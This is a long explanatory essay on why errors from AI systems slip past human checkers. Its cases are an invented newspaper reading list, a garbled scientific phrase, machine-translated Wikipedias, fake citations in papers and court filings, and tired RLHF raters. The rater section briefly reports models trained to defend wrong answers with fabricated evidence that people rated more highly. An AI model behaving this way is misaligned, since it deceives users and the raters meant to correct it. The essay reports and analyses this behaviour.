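On Sunday, May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times included a 64-page supplement called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". The Philadelphia Inquirer had run it three days earlier. Much of it was harmless advice, such as "Fly a kite on a breezy afternoon". It also recommended 15 books by well-known authors, but only five were real, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The invented ones included *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly Isabel Allende's first climate novel, and *The Rainmakers*, credited to Percival Everett, who had just won a Pulitzer Prize. CBS News noted that the five real books came last on the list.

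Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, put the list together. In his account, reported in Beres and Warzel's *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025), he had asked ChatGPT for recommendations and hadn't checked them, though he said he usually checked his sources. He did his freelance work late at night, after a day job that included proofreading, and had sometimes seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. So he knew how to check text but probably had little time or financial reason to do it. He told 404 Media, whose *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* was the first news report on the list, that he couldn't believe he had missed something "so obvious".

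Buscaglia sent his first draft to King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. King apparently accepted it without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Fictional fiction*, a report for the Associated Press, couldn't establish who at King was responsible for editing it. King said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia hadn't disclosed his use of it. But a ban doesn't help an editor spot invented books, and it gives a writer who has used ChatGPT a reason not to disclose it.

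The Sun-Times's circulation department had licensed the supplement to save money. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said nobody there had reviewed it and the company had not historically reviewed inserts from King. "We falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process", he said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. Melissa Bell, the company's chief executive, later counted her own quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The Inquirer's newsroom had no part in the supplement either. Yet both newspapers put their logos on the front, which gave readers reason to think their journalists vouched for it.

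A very light check would have been enough. Someone who looked up three of the 15 titles at random would have had a 98% chance of picking at least one invented book. Looking up only the first title, *Tidewater Dreams*, would also have worked, because that book was invented.

A book blogger known as Tina TBR was the one who noticed, and she posted a photo of the list on Instagram on Monday evening. One of her followers shared it on Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, and hundreds of people commented. When an executive emailed Bell about it at 8:44, she thought the photo was an AI-generated joke. 404 Media published its story two hours later.

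People then looked at the rest of the supplement. An article on hammocks had quoted a man as a national park official. Beres and Warzel contacted the man, who had never worked for the park service or spoken to Buscaglia. Another article quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University who doesn't seem to exist.

Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes the writer Dan Sinker, who argued that nobody involved had cared about the supplement, and that readers hadn't cared either, because it took two days for anyone to discover the problem. That seems unfair to the readers. An invented title looks much like a real one you haven't heard of, and most people would find out only when they tried to get the book. His criticism applies better to the people who sold and printed the list, since they were charging for it.

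King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia, but a spokeswoman declined to answer Ragan's questions about its AI policy. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its electronic edition and didn't charge subscribers for the issue, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. Under the newspaper's new policy, licensed material must be labeled with its origin and must not look like the newsroom's own work, and a standards team and editors review it together. Only the review would have stopped the list. Even a review can miss errors. Bell's long public apology needed a correction because she misstated which comics the newspaper buys from King.

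The Sun-Times wasn't checking these inserts even before Buscaglia used ChatGPT to write one. Someone who has to think of 15 summer books will mostly think of books that exist, so a newspaper could usually print such a list unread without recommending invented books. Buscaglia's use of ChatGPT removed that protection, and nobody at King or the newspapers knew they needed to replace it.

The newspaper's own statements strongly suggest that its staff assumed someone else had checked. Low stakes probably mattered too, since a newspaper would be unlikely to let its circulation department buy an investigation of the mayor and publish it unread. Newspapers that had bought King's material for years may also have thought errors were rare, although they weren't. Boredom is harder to establish. Checking book titles is dull, but Buscaglia didn't give that as his reason, and the newspaper's staff never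 started checking, so they can't have stopped out of boredom.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to photograph very small structures by passing a beam of electrons over their surface, but there is no such thing as "vegetative electron microscopy." In November 2022, a Russian chemist who goes by the name Paralabrax clathratus pointed out the phrase in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater, in a comment on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research.

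Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then searched Google Scholar and found the phrase in several other papers, most of which had authors from Iran (Retraction Watch, 2025). By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*).

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has two likely origins. One is a pair of bacteriology papers from the 1950s, printed in two columns. In one of them, "vegetative" is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the next column, and the software that converted the scanned pages into text apparently read straight across the gap. The other likely origin is a translation error. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appears in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian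 papers from 2017 and 2019.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase. They gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers and checked whether the models continued with the phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The much newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error. The researchers compared what was known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web text, as the most likely source.

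Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* presents this as apparent proof of Magazinov's theory that researchers got the phrase from AI systems trained on the bad scans. The test supports only part of that theory. GPT-3 continued the old papers in the same garbled way, which is good evidence that its training data included the garbled text. Common Crawl's role is an inference, but a reasonable one, because OpenAI had said it trained GPT-3 on the collection.

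It is much less certain that the phrase reached the published papers through the models. The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3, so the phrase can't have come from it. Later authors might have made the same translation mistake or copied the wording from earlier papers. Snoswell and colleagues found that the phrase became more common in the 2020s, but with 22 papers in total, a few authors could account for much of the increase.

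Continuing a paper about bacteria is also different from helping someone describe how they examined a new material. A more direct test would have the models write or polish ordinary methods sections and translate the correct Farsi term. If they produced the phrase in those tasks, the case that they introduced it into papers would be considerably stronger.

### How the journals responded

Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, after an investigation of a group of articles raised concerns including compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. Another publisher, MDPI, instead corrected an article so that it read "scanning electron microscopy".

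Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper that used the phrase, telling Retraction Watch that the journal's chief editor accepted it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, which isn't a vegetative structure. The paper's senior author was also an editor at the journal. The error survived even after someone had pointed it out, because the chief editor found a meaning for it. Elsevier later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues.

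Some of these papers may have come from fraud. The ibuprofen paper matched an advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered places on a list of authors. If people buy authorship and the peer review is compromised, the phrase is weak evidence that honest reviewers get too bored to read the methods.

Honest readers skim too. In the comments on Retraction Watch's article, several people objected that the picture of the 1959 paper only showed a column break. Other commenters pointed out, with some irritation, that the article itself had given that explanation.

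### From one page to many

Each of these errors was easy to make and would have been easy to fix at the start. Looking up *Tidewater Dreams* takes about a minute. The Sun-Times has a paid Sunday circulation of 51,000, according to Ragan. If one copy in fifty led somebody to spend a minute looking for the book, readers would lose 1,020 minutes, or 17 hours, because the writer skipped that check.

Given that loss, looking up a title is worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it is invented. But readers bear the loss, and each loses so little that hardly any will complain to the writer.

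An error does more harm if other people copy it. Suppose each page with the error leads, on average, to *r* new pages that repeat it. If *r* is below 1, the expected total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) pages, which is two pages when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total keeps growing for as long as people copy at that rate.

Checking lowers *r*. The table starts with *r* = 1.2 and assumes that anyone who checks finds the error and doesn't repeat it.

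| Share of copiers who check | New pages per page | Pages after ten rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 32 | No limit |
| One in four | 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| One in two | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Containing the error doesn't require anyone to check everything, but someone has to check. Each copy makes the error look better established. A reader who might question a phrase in one paper may take it for an unfamiliar technique after finding it in 22, even if all 22 go back to the same bad scan or mistranslation. If each reader relies on earlier ones in this way, the share who check falls as the error spreads.

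Search engines help an error spread by making old copies easy to find, and a citation can lend a bad source some of the credibility of the paper that cites it. A language model that has learned a phrase can repeat it to any number of users, whereas a person who copies it usually produces one more page. Correcting the original page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Removing every page with the phrase from future training data would also remove the articles that explain the mistake, as Snoswell and colleagues point out about their own article.

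The known damage from "vegetative electron microscopy" is small. Twenty-two papers are very few beside the millions that researchers publish each year, and most specialists would guess which technique the authors meant. The phrase is more useful for studying how errors spread, because its wording is odd enough to trace. A wrong melting point could spread the same way without anyone being able to trace it.

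### Wikipedia in small languages

Copying does more harm where few people can recognise a mistake. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) opens with Kenneth Wehr, a German who took over managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years earlier. He began by deleting almost everything, because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise. One of the Greenlandic articles gave Canada's population as 41.

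Other editions have similar problems. According to MIT Technology Review, volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages with more than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. Some of the machine-translated text may be accurate.

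Someone who pastes in a translation may not know the language well enough to check it, and may expect a native speaker to fix it later. That often happens on English Wikipedia, but a small edition may have only a handful of active editors. Developers also train translation systems and language models on text from the web, and Wikipedia can make up a large part of that text for a language with little other writing online. A system trained on bad translations may then produce more of them for the next well-meaning contributor.

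A grammatical translation can still be inaccurate. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes people who were paid to translate existing articles with AI. Some of the translations had different sources from the originals or new sentences with no source. Others had whole paragraphs based on unrelated material. A fluent speaker who read only the translation could easily miss these changes, because finding them requires opening the sources. Wikipedia editors found them and restricted a number of the contributors.

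Checking went better in a project described by the National Library of Wales, in which people used AI to produce 1,000 short encyclopedia articles and checked them before publication. Almost all the articles needed small corrections, but producing and checking them took a fraction of the time it would have taken to write them from scratch. The work must have been fairly tedious, and an error in any one article would have done little harm, so the project is a counterexample to the idea that people inevitably neglect such work.

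Like the transcriptionists who corrected doctors' dictation, the Welsh checkers knew that checking was their job and kept finding mistakes. The project had also asked other Welsh editors to agree before it published the main batch.

### The errors nobody has noticed

All these examples suffer from selection bias because they include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. The reading list became famous partly because living novelists could deny having written the books. If ChatGPT had recommended real books with wrong descriptions, there might have been no complaints. People found the invented experts in the other articles only after the book list had given them a reason to look.

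Errors with distinctive wording, such as the phrase about microscopy, are easier to find than others. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes nonexistent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, which people can search for because they recur. Such searches find only errors that people already know about, and Freethink notes the same limitation in the method that Snoswell and colleagues used.

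A collection of scandals therefore can't show how common escaped errors are, or whether they are more common in dull text than in interesting text. It leaves out the errors nobody found and the supplements that an editor read and corrected. Estimating a rate requires choosing the text before looking for errors.

The best example comes from academic references. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers from five large publishers for each month. The software flagged references that it couldn't match to real publications and ranked the papers by how suspicious they looked. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand.

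Sixty-five of the 100 had at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist. Another 22 had suspicious references that turned out to be genuine, and the other 13 remained unclear. Sixty-five out of 4,000 is about 1.6%. If that rate holds for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference.

Sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about 85,000 to 140,000, and the five publishers don't represent all of scholarship. The true number is probably higher, because the journalists didn't check the few hundred other papers that the software flagged as carrying some risk, and because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references. But people made mistakes in references long before AI, so language models may not be responsible for all 65.

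In a separate study of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences, the share with at least one potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

Formatting a reference list is dull, low-stakes work, because one bad reference seldom changes a paper's conclusions. But neither study measured how carefully the same authors checked their data or arguments, so we can't tell from the figures whether checking slipped further on references than elsewhere. Bad references may just be easier to catch, because anyone can look up whether a publication exists.

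Authors can also check their references and still publish a false one. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who builds tools to detect fabricated papers, received an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a paper he had posted online in 2021, but the citation named the wrong journal and its link didn't lead to his paper. One of the dental paper's authors said they had independently verified the references ChatGPT suggested, and that this corrupted one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the citation. A check made halfway through the writing doesn't cover what an AI system changes afterwards, such as when someone asks it to format the reference list.

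Editors have started to check more. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses software to flag odd references and then examines them by hand, which she didn't do before 2025. Grounded AI says its software flags about ten times as many possible problems in submissions as in published work. The company infers that publishers catch most of the problems, but journals also reject many weak papers for other reasons, which removes those papers' bad references too.

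An organisation that can't sample on this scale can still estimate how many errors it is missing by having two people check the same text separately. If the first person finds ten errors and the second finds eight, including four of the first person's, then the second person caught 40% of the errors the first one found. If they caught the same share of all the errors, there were about 20 in total. Together the two people found 14, so about six remain. The real number is probably higher, because an error that one person misses is often hard for the other to see too.

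The reference software has a similar limitation. It can detect when a cited paper doesn't exist, but a reference to a real paper that doesn't support the author's claim will still match the databases. Somebody still has to read the paper to find that error.

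## Court filings: unchecked citations where the stakes are high

Lawyers have stronger reasons than most authors to check their references. A judge or an opponent may look up any earlier court decision they cite, and an invented one can damage the client's case and get the lawyer fined, publicly reprimanded or removed from the case. Yet a lawyer filed unchecked AI output even in an appeal against a murder conviction, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

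### What checking a citation involves

A legal citation typically gives the case name, a number that locates the decision in a law report or database, a page, the court and the date. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real filings into five kinds, each found by a different check.

| Error | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Search for it in a legal database |
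| The name and number belong to different cases | Look up the number and compare the names |
| The page is wrong | Open the decision at that page |
| The quotation is invented or altered | Compare it with the decision word by word |
| The case is real but doesn't support the claim | Read enough of the decision to know what the court held |

Checking citations is repetitive even when the case is gripping, and in a brief written without AI, nearly every search confirms that the citation is fine. Reading the brief closely can't replace these searches, because an invented case looks just like a real one.

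Software can do only part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The best system, which used GPT-5 and could search legal databases, found 84% of the errors but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its overall score implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms, which a person would have to check one by one.

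### One brief, five signatures

Lexos Media sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the cursor image on a website. In June 2025, Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Overstock also argued that Lexos couldn't prove its case without him, so a lot depended on Lexos's response. The judge's order in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026) describes how the lawyers prepared that response.

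The lawyer who wrote the brief had practised for more than thirty years. He worked with a single employee, and his mother and aunt were both seriously ill. After writing a first draft, he asked ChatGPT for cases that fitted the facts. For the second draft, he asked it to play the judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, with supporting case law. He said he had meant to check the results, but either thought he had already done so or was too distracted.

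Five lawyers signed the brief, and they filed it on 7 July, the day it was due.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Why he didn't check the citations | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel | Wrote it with ChatGPT | Meant to, but didn't | $5,000 |
| Lead attorney | Never looked at it | Left it to the co-counsel | $3,000 |
| Senior counsel | Never looked at it | Worked on another motion, then went on holiday | $3,000 |
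| Local counsel | Read all of it and filed it | Saw nothing suspicious and relied on the drafters | $1,000 |
| Junior associate | Corrected typos and exhibit numbers | Nobody expected him to review a senior lawyer's research | None |

The brief cited a case that doesn't exist, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. Its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge reading the brief, had handled. Other citations attached invented quotations to real cases. In one of those cases, the appeals court had approved excluding an expert who relied on a wrong definition, which was the opposite of what Lexos needed.

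Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table with their reply. Robinson learned of the problem only when she reviewed the filings several months later. In February 2026, she ruled that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A lawyer can't delegate that duty to a colleague. She fined the co-counsel and removed him from the case, but did not fine the associate because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

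Lexos lost the case in March. According to Law360's *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.Com, Inc*, Lexos's theory of infringement didn't fit the court's reading of the patents, so the invented citations may not have affected the outcome.

The local counsel had spotted and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, so he wasn't careless about citations in general. But he looked up only those that seemed wrong, and ChatGPT's seemed right. The lead attorney's firm had banned AI, but the ban didn't apply to the co-counsel, who worked elsewhere.

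### When colleagues' citations are usually right

Lawyers at the firm Butler Snow relied on one another in much the same way. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a partner added five citations from ChatGPT to two motions on behalf of a former prison commissioner. The lawyer who filed the motions corrected grammar and typos but didn't usually check citations that his supervisors had added. A second partner looked at one of the motions for at most 15 minutes on a Sunday night. He read mainly the facts and the headings, because his colleague had already reviewed it.

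Leaving the partners' citations unchecked seems to have done little harm before. Twenty-eight lawyers from another firm rechecked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings that the team had worked on since April 2023, and found no other invented citations. The partners usually took citations from earlier briefs, so colleagues could skip checking them at little risk, much as newspapers once could with a list of summer books. ChatGPT made errors far more likely, and the colleagues didn't know that the partner had used it.

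### Tedium or a wrong guess about errors?

Both cases fit the idea that tedium can lead people to skip checks even when the stakes are high. In each, a lawyer read the argument but didn't check the citations. Both were in the same document and affected the same client, so a difference in stakes doesn't easily explain why the argument got more attention. But the lawyers may also have skipped the citations because checking them takes longer than reading and they expected few errors. None of them gave boredom as a reason. Liu and colleagues cite several other cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time.

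A citation can also seem minor in an important case. One of the Alabama motions concerned only when a prisoner would give evidence, as everyone agreed that he would have to. The lawyers had cited invented decisions for points that real decisions supported, and they may have seen the citations as a formality in an argument they knew was right. The judge, Anna Manasco, called it "pure luck" that real cases existed and refused to treat this as a reason to reduce the penalty.

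Someone who knows that citations came from a chatbot can't easily justify skipping the check to save time. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. With GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, 6.57% of the citations were to cases that don't exist or gave the wrong name for a real one. The Alabama filings averaged about seven citations each. If errors are independent, seven citations from GPT-5.1 have about a 38% chance of including at least one of these errors.

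Suppose that looking up seven cases takes 15 minutes and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. The check costs $75, so it is worthwhile if it prevents at least a 2.5% chance of a $3,000 fine. With a 38% chance of an error, the check would be worthwhile even if only one faulty filing in 15 led to a fine. The possible harm to the client makes it more worthwhile.

Colleagues who thought a person had found the citations, by contrast, had good reason to expect no invented cases, since they had seen thousands of sound citations before. Like the worker in Lijo's model who underestimates the error rate, they might have skipped the check even if they had found it interesting, though they still had a legal duty to make it.

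### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about content invented by AI, most of it false citations. The list had 129 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court cases*) and 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

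Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the list in October 2026, when it had 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 (68%) were from the United States, though American court records are easier to search than most. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

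Cases involving people without lawyers are poor evidence about whether tedium makes people skip checks. Many of these litigants can't use the commercial databases needed for a proper check, and some don't know that AI systems invent cases. Lawyers have the training, the databases and a professional duty to check, so their failures to do so are harder to explain.

The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI systems.

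Part of this fall may disappear as more cases come to light. The list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 logged for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were probably older decisions. Even so, the list's growth seems to have slowed, from about 150 cases a month over the previous year to about 100. Charlotin also told Bloomberg Government, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that keeping up the database was starting to feel like "a bit too much", which makes the slowdown harder to interpret.

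### Why the list can't give a failure rate

Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but his list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't confirm it. He notes in its description that it doesn't track every false citation or every use of AI in court filings. To work out how often lawyers' checking fails, we would need to know how many AI-assisted drafts contained invented citations before anyone checked them, and how many of the errors that lawyers missed were later discovered.

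The table gives two imaginary situations that would both produce the 361 American cases involving lawyers.

| | Careful lawyers | Careless lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted drafts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty drafts that lawyers filed | 361 | 722 |
| Share of those that reached the list | All | Half |
| Cases on the list | 361 | 361 |
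| Share of faulty drafts that lawyers failed to correct | 0.4% | 36% |

The failure rate is a hundred times higher in the second situation, and the list looks the same.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines complaints filed by people without lawyers in two large categories of federal civil cases for signs of AI drafting. About 13.9% of the complaints written without a court template seemed to be AI-drafted, after allowing for the share that the method would flag even before ChatGPT existed. The estimate doesn't cover lawyers, and a complaint can be AI-drafted without containing an invented case.

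### Have penalties changed anything?

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a dollar amount for 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204, counting both fines and payments towards opponents' legal fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the cases.

Manasco thought fines were too weak, so she publicly reprimanded three of the Butler Snow lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer cases to cite. But the number of cases could grow even if penalties had some effect, because lawyers' use of AI was growing too. If the number of AI-assisted filings quadrupled while penalties halved the share with invented citations, the number of cases would still double.

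The recent slowdown doesn't prove that penalties work either. AI systems may have improved, as Charlotin believes, but Liu and colleagues found that the share of invented citations fell from about 25% with early versions of ChatGPT to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. They didn't test the systems released in 2026. Errors may also have become harder to notice, for instance if AI systems now cite more real cases that don't support the argument.

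Some lawyers failed to check properly even after an opponent had caught them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents told the court that his brief contained invented quotations. The next day he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. In another case, described in *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, 2026), lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it. These lawyers can't have thought that errors were rare or that nobody would look. But such cases attract attention because they are extreme, so they don't show how most lawyers behave after a warning.

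Rule 11 doesn't apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent powers to punish the Butler Snow lawyers. Some authorities are making the duty to check more explicit. Texas, for example, has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations and quotations aren't fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). A signature alone may not help much, since all five of Lexos's lawyers had signed.

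### Errors that somebody is looking for

Court filings may seem badly checked partly because so many people look for mistakes in them. An opposing lawyer who finds an invented case can discredit the other side and sometimes receive money. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, Bloomberg Government reports. Nobody has a similar incentive to find a wrong date in meeting minutes, and no opposing doctor checks the advice a patient receives.

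Suppose a law firm produces 1,000 court filings and 1,000 sets of internal minutes, and its staff miss errors in 10 of the filings and 100 sets of the minutes. If opponents and judges expose half of the faulty filings, and colleagues notice one faulty set of minutes in a hundred, the firm will hear about five bad filings and one bad set of minutes. It will seem to have a problem with its filings, although its staff check the minutes far less well.

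The court cases therefore show that high stakes aren't always enough to make people check, but they are consistent with the claim that checking weakens most on tedious, low-stakes work.

Even in court, citation errors are not reliably caught. An opponent who also depends on AI may not look up the citations. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports on a dispute in which a judge found that both sides had used it. Some errors also went unnoticed long before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues ran their AI system on briefs from that period and found several citation errors in filings to state supreme courts.

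An audit like *Nature*'s check of scientific references doesn't depend on opponents to catch errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a much larger audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which estimated that at least 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. A similar audit of randomly chosen court filings would measure how often errors escape checking. If it also covered internal memos by the same lawyers, it could test whether they check low-stakes work less carefully. One obstacle is that much American case law is easiest to search in databases that charge for access.

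Consultants' reports get less scrutiny than court filings, even when the subject matters just as much. In 2025, Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government, at a cost of about A$440,000, on a system for penalising welfare recipients who didn't meet their obligations. Those people could lose their payments, but checking the report's references was still tedious. The published version cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later corrected it, disclosed that it had used an AI system and refunded part of the fee. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a similar embarrassment at another large consultancy.

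Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, exposed the problem with the Deloitte report. He became suspicious because it credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of. He wasn't opposing Deloitte in court, and nobody had paid him to check the references. If the report had credited the invented book to someone he didn't know of, he might not have questioned it.

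## Paid raters who judge text for AI training

AI companies pay thousands of people to judge AI answers all day, mostly answers to strangers' questions. The work is repetitive and a single mistake seems harmless, but together the ratings influence how a chatbot answers everyone.

### From ratings to a chatbot

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. A simpler version of the job is to pick the better of two answers.

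Companies use such judgements in reinforcement learning with human feedback, which fine-tunes a chatbot after it has processed massive amounts of text, as the AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* explains. In the usual method, a second AI system, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B is

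1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to 73%. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. Companies also compare chatbots by counting how often people prefer one system's answers to another's.

A low rating makes similar answers less likely in future, though it can't stop a bad answer from reaching the person who asked. A wrong answer that gets a high rating is the equivalent of an error that gets past a checker.

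Checking properly can take longer than the job allows. Ed Stackhouse, who assessed answers from Google's Bard chatbot, said workers could get two minutes for a task that took 15, according to Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023). Boredom plays a part too. A contractor who was fired for using AI to train OpenAI's models said, "I felt no joy in the work", in an interview for Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026).

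### Random carelessness and shared habits

Another contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They weren't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too, and they were roughly right about the random choices.

Suppose raters choose between a short, correct answer and a long, confident, wrong one, and a careful rater picks the correct answer 70% of the time. The table shows how often the correct answer wins under different kinds of carelessness, if two in five raters are careless.

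| Raters | One rating | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 70% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Two in five choose at random | 62% | 80% | 99% |
| Two in five always choose the longer answer | 42% | 29% | 5% |

Collecting more ratings almost cancels out the choices that raters make at random, but when raters share a habit, it makes the wrong result more certain. This also holds even if a company collects only one rating per pair of answers, because a reward model learns from many pairs.

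In this example, random carelessness would still mean that a company needed about three times as many ratings to be equally sure which answer is better. Deliberately picking the worse answer does more harm per rating, but saboteurs would have to make up about 29% of an otherwise careful group of raters before the majority favored the worse answer.

The contractor's argument fails if bored raters don't choose at random. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) point out in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters look for shortcuts and are more likely to judge superficial properties such as fluency than facts, which take effort to check. If many tired raters take the same shortcut, their mistakes won't cancel out.

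### A preference for long and confident answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured what people reward in AI answers, using 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023. Up to four AI systems answered each prompt, and the person scored each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which system wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen.

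Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, the strongest association among the 12 features measured. This difference is modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between a person's best and worst scores for a prompt, but it appeared throughout the collection. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

Chen and colleagues didn't check the facts, and some longer answers were probably more informative, so the 5.56 points probably aren't all bias. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight.

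Other data suggest a smaller preference for length. In a public collection of ratings from Anthropic, the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). But even a slight preference can matter, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length. It also cites a study in which trained models learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence. People approved of the models' answers more, although they were hardly more correct.

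Hosking and colleagues tested how a confident tone affects error checking. They gave AI systems hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to mark errors. The researchers carefully marked 300 of the examples themselves for comparison. The crowd workers missed some factual errors, and more when the answer sounded assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks aren't a perfect standard.

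A company can correct for a known habit, but doing so has drawbacks. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that correcting for length left a second bias in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer.

### Crowd workers who use AI

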